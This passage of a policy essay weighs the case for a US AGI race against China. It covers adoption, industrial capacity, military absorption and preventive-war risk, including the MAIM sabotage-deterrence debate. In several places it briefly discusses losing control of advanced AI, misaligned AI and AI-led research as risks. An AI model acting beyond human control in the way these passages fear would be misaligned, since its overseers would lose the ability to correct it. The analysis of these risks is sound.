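On the same day, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are supposed to check that the controls work. The government doesn't choose the auditors or set a common test. Trump called the standards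 "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The accord appropriates no money and gives the government no new legal powers, but it does have some deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA. The Commission wanted the government to help companies build AGI faster, whereas the accord calls for them to show that their models are under control.

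Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. It is a task force of senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its main product will be a report on the risks of AI. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* says the first meeting, on October 15, established the task force for 120 days, so its term should end in mid-February 2027. The White House chief of staff can extend the term or move the work to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which cites Politico's account of the charter.

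The Force can coordinate agencies and make recommendations, but it can't fund a lab or take one over. It is developing ways for labs to warn the government about breaches and hacks. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter also proposes examining whether to require such warnings by law. But NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. Enforcement stays with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which has formed its own task force to coordinate its cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Force appears to have no separate budget, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that Congress hasn't authorized its strategy.

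Aschenbrenner predicted that officials would step in once they saw what AI could do. After a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, officials have become more involved, but as supervisors. Clayton has cited the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, which regulate private firms rather than replace them.

An earlier document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains most of the government's measures to protect model weights from foreign spies. In June, Trump gave agencies 120 days to form security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff and strengthen data center defenses. The memorandum also calls for a plan to build high-security computing facilities, if Congress provides the money. This is much of what Harris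 and Harris wanted the government to do about theft, and it doesn't require a national project. But a lab that thinks tighter security would slow it down can still refuse to take part.

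## Do adoption and industrial capacity matter more than being first?

Many critics of a Manhattan Project for AGI would rather the United States put its money and attention into spreading the use of AI and rebuilding American industry. They argue that a country can be first with a technology and still lose to a rival that uses it more, or that manufactures more of the products the technology helps design. The critics often treat adoption and industrial capacity as one issue, but a country can use AI in every office and still be unable to build enough ships.

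### Ding's theory of diffusion

Most versions of the adoption argument draw on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that each past industrial revolution most benefited the country that spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. This took decades and mattered more than inventing the technology.

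*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, as one that keeps improving for a long time, finds uses in most industries, and delivers most of its benefits only after people change other technologies to suit it. For example, early factories had one steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a single electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which meant rebuilding the factory's whole power system.

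In the older view, which Ding calls the "leading sector" theory, countries rise by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. A government that believes this will guard its inventions and train a few brilliant experts. Ding recommends training a very large number of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to farms, banks and factories. He calls the schools and programs that produce them "skill infrastructure".

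Ding's best example is the late nineteenth century. Germany had top chemists and dominated the chemical industry, one of the most advanced of its time, yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He credits the spread of machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into precise shapes. Good enough machine tools let factories make interchangeable parts, so workers no longer had to file each piece to fit. American gunmakers developed these methods, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars later adopted them.

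Each new industry needed mechanical engineers, mostly to adapt methods others had invented. The United States had been building a supply of them. Under the Morrill Act of 1862, Congress gave states land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanic arts". Engineers also agreed on common standards for things like screw threads, so one supplier's parts would fit another's machines. Even in chemistry, where Germany had the better scientists, the United States did more to spread basic processes across other industries, according to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding.

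Japan in the 1980s is a closer parallel to the present worry about China. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and by the early 1990s Japan's income per person had reached about 85% of the American level. But computers spread further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom later that decade. Ding and Dafoe partly credit American universities, which responded better to the demand for computing skills.

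The German case is Ding's strongest evidence because the country with the famous inventions was not the one that gained most. His other cases separate invention from use less clearly, since Britain both developed the steam engine and used it best, and the United States did much the same with the computer. A supporter of racing could argue that being first helped both countries. Ding also tests his theory with statistics from many countries, but there have been only three industrial revolutions to learn from.

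Ding's question is also narrower than the one in the AGI debate. On a podcast transcribed by ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, he said he wasn't trying to fully explain why Britain became a great power. He wanted to know whether and how technology made it the most productive economy. That leaves open whether one invention could win a war before anyone had time to spread it.

### What Ding's reviewers doubt

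Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts, complains that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Even if a government guesses right, the benefits arrive decades later, after the politicians who funded them have left office. He also finds the book "devoid of politics" because it leaves out the people who lose when a technology spreads and who will fight it.

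Ding replies that researchers can spot likely candidates early, for instance by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. He accepts that he has left the politics for others to study. But he thinks leaders can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as excluding Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

David Kang of the University of Southern California says Japan was too small to catch up with America, but China has four times America's population, so its economy could match America's with a quarter of the income per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He puts China's economy at about 65% of America's, below Japan's peak of 71%.

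Ding concludes that the United States is well placed to win the contest to spread AI. People who cite him to warn that China is winning often omit this conclusion. He repeated it in his October 2025 reply to Drezner and colleagues, and added that officials were too fixated on stopping advanced inventions from leaking to China. His theory is therefore more useful for arguing that fears of leaks are excessive than for raising alarm about Chinese adoption.

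### Five races instead of one

Kahl and Mitre turned the adoption argument into a program for Washington in July 2025, in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of that essay, list five races with China:

- The race to innovate, which includes the sprint to AGI. American models are months ahead, and Kahl and Mitre want the government to help labs get power, data and talent, enforce export controls and protect labs from spies.
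- The race to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. American agencies buy slowly and don't get early access to new models, while China can make its companies work with its military.
- The race to use AI across the economy. The United States is strong in software, but China is ahead in factories. They propose tax credits and grants for industrial AI, along with retraining and better unemployment benefits.
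- The race to supply the rest of the world. American investors prefer rich countries, and China offers poorer ones subsidized systems that are good enough.
- The race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try not to run. Kahl and Mitre suggest crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China, such as sharing information about accidents.

They think the United States leads narrowly in the first race and is much weaker in the other four. This makes their position easier to defend than a claim that the frontier doesn't matter. Aschenbrenner would agree with most of what they propose for the first race.

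They don't provide a way to choose when the races conflict. Strict chip controls help protect the American lead in models, but they can leave foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. Giving soldiers a new model quickly helps with military use, but it leaves less time for the safety tests that would prevent a race to the bottom. A government has limited attention and can't do everything on the list, so it has to set priorities. The case for an AGI program at least makes clear which goal comes first.

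Other versions put more weight on the public. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), which CNAS also promoted, compares AI to a marathon and recommends teaching Americans how to use it. It proposes that libraries hold demonstrations, as the Rural Electrification Administration did in the 1930s to show farming communities what a refrigerator could do. A population that understands AI would also give the armed forces and intelligence agencies more people to recruit.

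In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that safety testing and worker protections would speed up adoption because people resist technology they don't trust. They cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. The argument is plausible, but the survey supports it only weakly. Some people in China may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes, and Americans use many products made by companies they distrust.

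Klaassen and McDonald also think China may be years ahead in deployment, and their evidence is mixed. They cite 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, which is a good sign of real use. They also say that virtual doctors at Agent Hospital treat thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy. This is weak evidence because the project began as a simulation in which AI also played the patients, and the 93% score came from medical exam questions.

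### When wider use beats a better model

The adoption argument is right that a country with weaker AI can benefit more than its rival if it uses that AI more widely. Suppose one country's AI has a capability of 100, and people use it in 20% of the work it is suitable for. Its rival's AI has a capability of 80, but people there use it in 40% of suitable work. If the benefit is capability multiplied by use, the country with the better AI gets 20 and its rival gets 32.

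To catch up, the country with the better AI could raise its adoption from 20% to 32%. Or it could keep adoption at 20% and improve its AI from 100 to 160, which would make that AI twice as capable as its rival's instead of a quarter better. If rivals copy each other within months, a lead that large will be hard to keep, so raising adoption looks easier.

The multiplication assumes that an AI with 80% of the capability is 80% as useful for every task. That may be roughly right for a lot of office work. But if breaking into a well-defended network takes 90% of the capability, an AI with 80% can't do it, however many people have access to that AI.

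If half of all suitable work had a threshold like that, the rival could use its AI only in the other half. Forty percent of that half is 20% of the total, so its benefit would fall from 32 to 16, and the country with the better AI would be ahead. The rival keeps its advantage as long as less than 37.5% of the work is beyond its AI. In war, adding up benefits across tasks may be the wrong measure, because a single task, such as finding every enemy submarine, could matter more than all the others combined.

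The example also fails if a small number of users can improve the AI itself. A few thousand researchers hardly affect a country's adoption rate. But if they used AI to automate their research and raised its capability from 100 to 1,000, their country's benefit would rise to 200 even if nobody outside the lab changed how they work. To catch up, its rival would have to copy the new system, because an AI with a capability of 80 yields a benefit of only 80 even at 100% adoption.

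So the adoption argument is strongest for AI that improves at about the same rate everywhere. It doesn't refute the claim that recursive self-improvement will make a small lead grow. Critics who reject that claim need the separate evidence about leaks and bottlenecks.

### Who can build things?

Industrial capacity would matter even if AI stopped improving, and it also affects what a country can do with a better AI. Hypothetical numbers illustrate Fearon's point that even a brilliant design still has to be manufactured. Suppose an American AI designs a better drone four months before a Chinese AI does, and American factories make 5,000 a month. The United States would have 20,000 by the time China started production. If Chinese factories made 20,000 a month, China would catch up in about 40 days.

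Ding and Dafoe find a similar problem in the history of electricity. In 1904, the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat by interfering with enemy signals. But Russia had a weak electrical industry, and its electricity output per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, so it couldn't take full advantage of electricity's many other military uses, including wireless, searchlights, submarine engines and systems for aiming guns.

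Ding and Dafoe conclude that latecomers don't automatically catch up in a general-purpose technology, because its military uses depend on civilian workers, companies and infrastructure. This partly supports the race argument, since it means some technological leads last, but those leads belong to the country with the industrial base.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, makes the fullest recent case for rebuilding that base. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) says Americans expected their inventions to turn into economic and military power automatically, while China worked at converting inventions into power. Like Arbel and Tokson, he thinks the competition has no finish line. In his account, Beijing wants to control goods that other countries can't do without, such as processed rare earths, drug ingredients and batteries.

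Sullivan's main claim about innovation is that when factories leave a country, innovation leaves too. Engineers learn by making things and fixing what goes wrong. China first captured the battery supply chain, then moved ahead in improving batteries, and now makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries. If this pattern is general, a country that concentrates on inventing and leaves production to others will eventually get worse at inventing.

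He wants more federal research money, easier immigration for engineers, faster permits, and public support for strategic industries, such as price floors and government purchases. One of his models is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to develop and deliver a Covid vaccine. That model suits his proposals for batteries and drones fairly well, because officials can count the output. It would be less useful for reviving manufacturing in general, which has no single product.

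Sullivan still thinks the frontier matters. The administration he served imposed the 2022 chip controls, and he considers computing power one of America's most decisive advantages. He also credits Ding with the point that countries have to use what they invent, and says the Soviet Union lost the Cold War technology competition because it didn't.

Figures from Klaassen and McDonald, the International Federation of Robotics, Colin Kahl and the US Office of Naval Intelligence show that the two countries' strengths are uneven.

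| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in electricity demand in a year | About 130 terawatt-hours | About 600 terawatt-hours | Klaassen and McDonald |
| New industrial robots, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Manufacturing workers | 13 million | 105 million | Klaassen and McDonald |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | About 70% | About 10% | Kahl |
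| Annual shipbuilding capacity, 2023 estimate | Under 0.1 million tons | About 23 million tons | Office of Naval Intelligence |

Electricity is probably the Chinese advantage that matters most for AI itself. Chan cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030. China's total electricity demand grew by more than that in a single year, and its power system met the increase. In 2025 China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity. About 80% of this was wind and solar, which produce much less electricity over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear power, but the addition is still very large.

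Cheap power also helps China get around its worst shortage, which is of advanced AI chips. Chinese AI chips are individually much weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei connects hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. This approach is limited by how many good chips China's factories can make. According to Chan, Chinese chipmakers aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

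China's lead in robot installations mostly reflects the size of its manufacturing workforce. It installed almost nine times as many robots as the United States but has about eight times as many manufacturing workers, so it added 2.8 robots per thousand workers, compared with 2.6 in the United States. For Ding's theory, which is about productivity, that difference is small. In a long war, total output would matter more, and China's lead there is huge. China is also trying to get ahead in humanoid robots. Chan says one company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 of them last year, though American firms have some of the best software for controlling robots.

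Munitions are a good test of how fast the United States can expand production when it wants to. The US Army was making about 14,000 large artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Three years later, with plenty of money and political support, it was making about 40,000, against a target of 100,000. The technology is more than a century old, but the army was short of explosives and production lines, and a better design wouldn't have fixed either shortage. China doesn't publish its munitions output, so outsiders can't properly compare the two countries.

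The gap in drones may be wider. In November 2025 Daniel Driscoll, the secretary of the army, told Reuters that the army bought about 50,000 drones a year and wanted to buy at least a million within two or three years. He estimated that Russia and Ukraine were each making about four million a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. Most of these drones are small and cheap, and they rely on batteries, motors and magnets, whose production China dominates. China has already cut off rare earths and magnets in trade disputes.

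The shipbuilding numbers mostly cover commercial ships, and a yard that builds cargo ships can't quickly switch to submarines. American warships are also larger and more capable on average. But in a long war over Taiwan, both navies would lose ships, and only China could replace and repair them in large numbers.

Supporters of the race reply that AGI would design better robots and factories and so create the missing capacity. Pimpale's forecast of much cheaper military hardware is one version of this argument. It could be right, but somebody would have to build the first such factories with existing machines, workers and power lines. China has more of all three, and it could use stolen or copied designs to expand from a larger base.

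American companies are spending heavily on data centers. When Chan testified in April, the four largest operators planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, and Tom's Hardware later put the figure at about $725 billion. This construction employs electricians, strains the supply of electrical transformers and gives the United States its lead in computing power, but it does little to increase the supply of shells, drones or ships.

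How much new industrial capacity would help also depends on when AGI arrives. A new shipyard or explosives plant takes years to build, so an American program that began now would add little by 2028 but could change the balance long before the 2040s.

### Why armies absorb AI slowly

A lead in AI models lasts months, but armed forces take years to make good use of a model. Electricity is again an example of slow adoption. Engineers developed a practical dynamo in 1871, and electricity had a notable part in the First World War more than 40 years later. Its military uses kept growing through the 1920s and 1930s.

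The delay begins with procurement, since the American military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. It then has to connect the model to old systems that store data in incompatible forms, often at different levels of secrecy. A model that summarizes reports well in an office may fail when the reports are late, contradictory or deliberately false, so the military has to test it under those conditions. Commanders have to decide what the model may do without human approval, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how units should change the way they fight when they have it, and soldiers then have to practice.

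Many models also depend on a connection to the cloud, which an enemy would try to cut. The Cipher Brief reports that the models OpenAI supplies to the Pentagon need this connection, so they can't be built into a weapon or sensor that has to work alone. In March the army announced Project ARIA to develop AI for places with poor or no communications, but the work is still at an early stage.

Suppose, for illustration, that American models are four months ahead, the Pentagon needs a year to put a new one into service, and the Chinese military needs six months. American soldiers would be using a year-old model. Chinese soldiers would have one as good as the best American model of ten months ago, so they would be two months ahead despite the American lead in the laboratory.

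Procurement delays do more harm when AI improves faster. If capability doubles every four months, a one-year delay leaves the Pentagon three doublings behind. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be fewer than two behind. So people who expect AI to improve very quickly have the most reason to care about how the Pentagon buys it.

The Pentagon appears to agree, at least in its stated policy. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. It called for the military to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and it merged several overlapping innovation offices into a smaller group. In the example, if the Pentagon met the 30-day target, American soldiers would be nine months ahead of Chinese soldiers instead of two months behind.

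The Cipher Brief says the budget didn't follow, but Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and something people trust enough to use in operations. A department can receive a model within 30 days and still spend two years learning where it fails. If the department skips that work, it risks putting an unreliable system in charge of something dangerous.

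The critics may exaggerate how much better China is at adopting AI for military use. Civil-military fusion, China's policy of making companies share technology with the military, gives the armed forces access to models, but it doesn't produce good data, realistic tests or commanders willing to trust a machine. China's armed forces also haven't fought a major war since 1979, so they have less recent combat experience to test AI against. The Cipher Brief's example of DeepSeek in military use is health care, which is very different from controlling a drone swarm.

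The argument from slow absorption is weakest where software can do the whole job. An intelligence agency could give a better hacking model to a few specialists soon after receiving it, without training an army or building a factory. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the American military already uses AI for intelligence and planning, and that the harder problem is on the battlefield. A four-month lead might therefore help with stealing secrets or disabling a network but make little difference to an infantry battalion.

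### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States vary by survey. The Stanford AI Index, as The Cipher Brief reports it, puts the country's adoption rate at 28%, 24th in the world. Klaassen and McDonald say 40% of firms in the United States and Europe have integrated AI into their work. The share of American businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). At that rate, half would be using it in a little under five years.

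McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

In software, much of the gain from AI is lost between writing code and getting people to use the product. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no matching increase. People still had to decide what was worth making, test it and persuade someone to use it. This looks similar to replacing a factory's steam engine with a motor but leaving the belts where they were.

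National adoption rates are also a poor measure of power. Singapore's rate in the Stanford ranking is 61%, more than twice America's, but nobody expects it to become a superpower. Download counts have a similar problem. Another article in The Cipher Brief credits Alibaba's Qwen models with more than 700 million downloads and 180,000 adapted versions. Chan says many developers choose Chinese models because they work well and cost little or nothing, and that Airbnb relies on Qwen for customer service. In Airbnb's case, the productivity gain goes to an American company. China gets influence over the tools other people build on, which is useful but isn't the economy-wide growth that Ding describes.

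The companies at the frontier also do a lot to spread AI, so the choice between being first and being widely used is partly false. Chan notes that American AI companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do, and Tesla and Google's Waymo are among the leaders in driverless cars. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, which counts as both innovation and adoption. Its later dispute with the Pentagon shows that military use of a good model can also decline for reasons unrelated to engineering.

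Better models may also be useful for more kinds of work. In the example of the two countries, capability and adoption were independent, but a business is much more likely to use an AI it doesn't have to check. If poor reliability is holding adoption back, frontier research could be the quickest way to increase adoption.

A more basic objection is that AI might change how technologies spread. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI could become the main driver of its own diffusion by replacing workers. Electrification required new wires, motors and buildings, whereas an AI agent runs on computers that most offices already have. It might also write the software that connects it to a company's old systems.

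AGI would pose a serious problem for Ding's theory. His explanation depends on a shortage of engineers, which a country can relieve only by educating people for decades. AGI could by definition do most of an engineer's work, so a country that had it, and enough chips to run many copies, could build its skill infrastructure in months. Being first would then matter much more than it did with machine tools.

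Other delays would remain. An AI engineer can't authorize a hospital to use a new treatment, and it can't install a transformer without a robot or an electrician. So AGI would probably spread quickly through software and research and much more slowly through factories, hospitals and armies. A good early indicator would be the gap between the code programmers write and the software they release, which should start to close if agents take over testing and integration as well.

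## Does racing to AGI make conflict more likely?

Even if being first to AGI brings less than supporters of the race expect, trying to be first could start a war. A country that expects its rival to gain lasting dominance has a reason to attack before that happens, which strategists call a preventive attack. Such an attack becomes more likely if the United States seems to be winning, whereas supporters of the race worry mostly about what happens if it loses.

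### How a false belief could start a war

Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, as Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An attack looks attractive to them when the perceived chance of being eclipsed, multiplied by the harm of being eclipsed, is greater than the harm they would risk by attacking, including retaliation and a wider war.

Suppose China's leaders count permanent American dominance as a loss of 100 and attacking American AI projects as a loss of 20. If they think an American project has a 10% chance of bringing that dominance, the expected loss from waiting is 10, so they wait. If speeches and leaked test results then raise their estimate to 30%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 30, and attacking looks better. That holds even if the true chance was 1% all along.

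This assumes that an attack would certainly stop the project. If it would only halve the chance of American dominance, China's leaders would have to put that chance above 40% to justify attacking. But a very low-cost attack can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If they put the chance of dominance at 30%, an operation that costs 1 is worth trying with only a 5% chance of stopping the project, because 5% of 30 is 1.5, which is more than the cost. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI projects would cost the attacker very little, so making such attacks likely to fail may not deter them.

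Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but this would prevent a war only if the leaders concerned believed it. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas like mutually assured destruction and get used to talking to each other, whereas with AI the balance could seem to change within weeks or months.

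Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a rational rival shouldn't let the leader finish. This objection is serious for Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to make whole arsenals obsolete, but much less serious for someone who only wants a modest lead.

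The historical record is mixed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries got the bomb. These cases show that governments feel the temptation to attack but can resist it. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case where strategic desperation did lead to a disastrous war, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similar desperation if they were about to lose the AGI race decisively.

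Chinese leaders may not be alarmed by an American push for AGI. Mueller points out that Beijing could be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, copy their work and then use it better. It would then want spies in American labs, and an attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will scale to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will follow American projects closely, because the labs probably can't keep Chinese spies out. Any alarm among Chinese leaders might therefore be fairly well founded.

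The leading country could also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. An American government that expected its lead to last only a few months might consider attacking Chinese projects to extend it.

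### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept much more of the race argument than most critics do. They reject a Manhattan Project because they think superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, and that a state that lost control of it could get everyone killed. The project would be hard to hide, since satellites could easily find the site and a large share of its researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues don't believe China would wait to find out whether the project would end in American domination or in disaster.

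They expect severe escalation to be the usual result, even if the project partly succeeds. In one of their scenarios, the American project gets ahead, nobody sabotages it, and people keep control of the AI, but the project never produces superintelligence. The balance of power barely changes, yet China treats the attempt as a bid for domination.

Critics also fear that a race would make officials accept absurd risks. Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of the AI if the alternative was losing to a rival.

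*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative to racing called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. If every government expects its project to be sabotaged, none gains much by starting one. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, because AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. On this view, states only have to recognize the situation and don't need long treaty negotiations first.

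In their scheme, a state would start with espionage and could move up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. Shielding a project from such measures would be hard. They estimate that a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that a project relying on one could cost several hundred billion dollars and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

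Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to stay stable without effort. They recommend that states:

- make clear in advance which actions would bring which response;
- agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972;
- build large data centers far from cities;
- keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states;
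- allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs commercial services.

AI systems might eventually inspect sites and report only whether they were following the rules, without revealing their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it would give states a reason to develop such methods.

MAIM relies less on the idea of world domination than it may seem to. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists domination as the first of MAIM's four main claims, but a government might also sabotage a rival because it feared the rival would lose control of its AI. That fear would remain even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons.

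Following their advice to build data centers far from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make rivals less reluctant to attack. Mueller mentions that a state can make its threats of retaliation more credible by placing likely targets near civilians. That would be a horrible policy, but it follows from the same logic of deterrence.

### RAND's objections

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first response to MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the main objections, which concern observability, the number of targets and escalation. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published a response to critics, but the original strategy already partly answers the objections.

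To justify starting a war, a government would need very good intelligence on its rival's AI progress. Mazarr doubts it would have intelligence that good, and sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than those who proposed MAIM acknowledge.

The lack of a clear threshold for action looks like a bigger problem now than it did in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research in which AI assists people. But Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude has been rising fast. Even a spy who read every message in the company might not know how high that share must be before Beijing should act.

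Hendrycks and colleagues answer that espionage is easy and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They are probably right about espionage. But a government that knows what a lab is doing may still be unable to predict the results. The two governments could agree on a threshold, such as a limit on how much research AI may do unsupervised, but that would require the kind of negotiation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

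Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a state would need to hit that many, because frontier training happens in a few very large data centers and there are subtler ways to disrupt a project. Such attacks would work better against one project than against several, because American labs are close enough in capability that disabling the leader might gain China only a few months. A Manhattan Project that merged the labs would give China a single target and a stronger reason to attack.

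Mazarr's most important objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, both sides have to stay ready to strike first. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government studying the other's labs for signs of danger. A country close to superintelligence might also hurry to finish, hoping the new system would protect it from attack.

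Better computer security could make conflict more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could enforce mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) only by threatening missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to be able to keep out terrorists, but think that trying to keep out the most capable states would fail, drive away foreign researchers and raise the risk of escalation. Harris and Harris want labs secured against those states. Brundage also disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues, and thinks the United States and China might each prefer the other's labs to be secure, just as each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be secure.

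To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to rely on covert cyberattacks, which a victim may not be able to distinguish from ordinary technical trouble. This is a problem for deterrence because a government that thinks its project failed by accident has no reason to stop. A government that knows rivals are ready to sabotage its project may also mistake a real accident for an attack.

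These are strong objections to MAIM as a policy but weaker ones to it as a prediction, because states may sabotage each other's projects even if both would be better off if neither did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below are made up, and the American payoff is listed first.

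| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets one more point by sabotaging, and the same is true for China. So both sabotage and get 1 point each, although each would have had 3 if neither had sabotaged. Root finds that wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the competition worse. The finding on repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Repetition may help less when one side thinks it can win permanently.

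Root also finds that shared dangers, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous capabilities, could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, suppose each country's sabotage also added ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 20 points. A country that chose sabotage would then gain one point but lose an expected two, so both would do better to cooperate. Here too, it matters whether leaders believe in the danger.

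### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches. Each changes a different part of the attacker's calculation.

- **Protect and preempt.** A state can hide or harden its AI facilities, defend them, and keep enough spare capacity to recover. This lowers an attack's chance of success, but the state pays the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. The approach can also mean striking the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war it was meant to prevent.
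- **Threaten and respond.** A state can raise the cost of an attack by promising to retaliate. This should work fairly well against a large missile strike, because everyone would know who launched it. It works less well against an attack that is small or hard to trace. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI projects may not be enough, since a country that is losing the race might gladly lose its own projects to stop the leader's.
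- **Reassure and reward.** A state can make its rival less afraid of coming second, for instance through joint projects, transparency or a share of the benefits. But promises can fail, and a country that is racing hard will find it difficult to look harmless.

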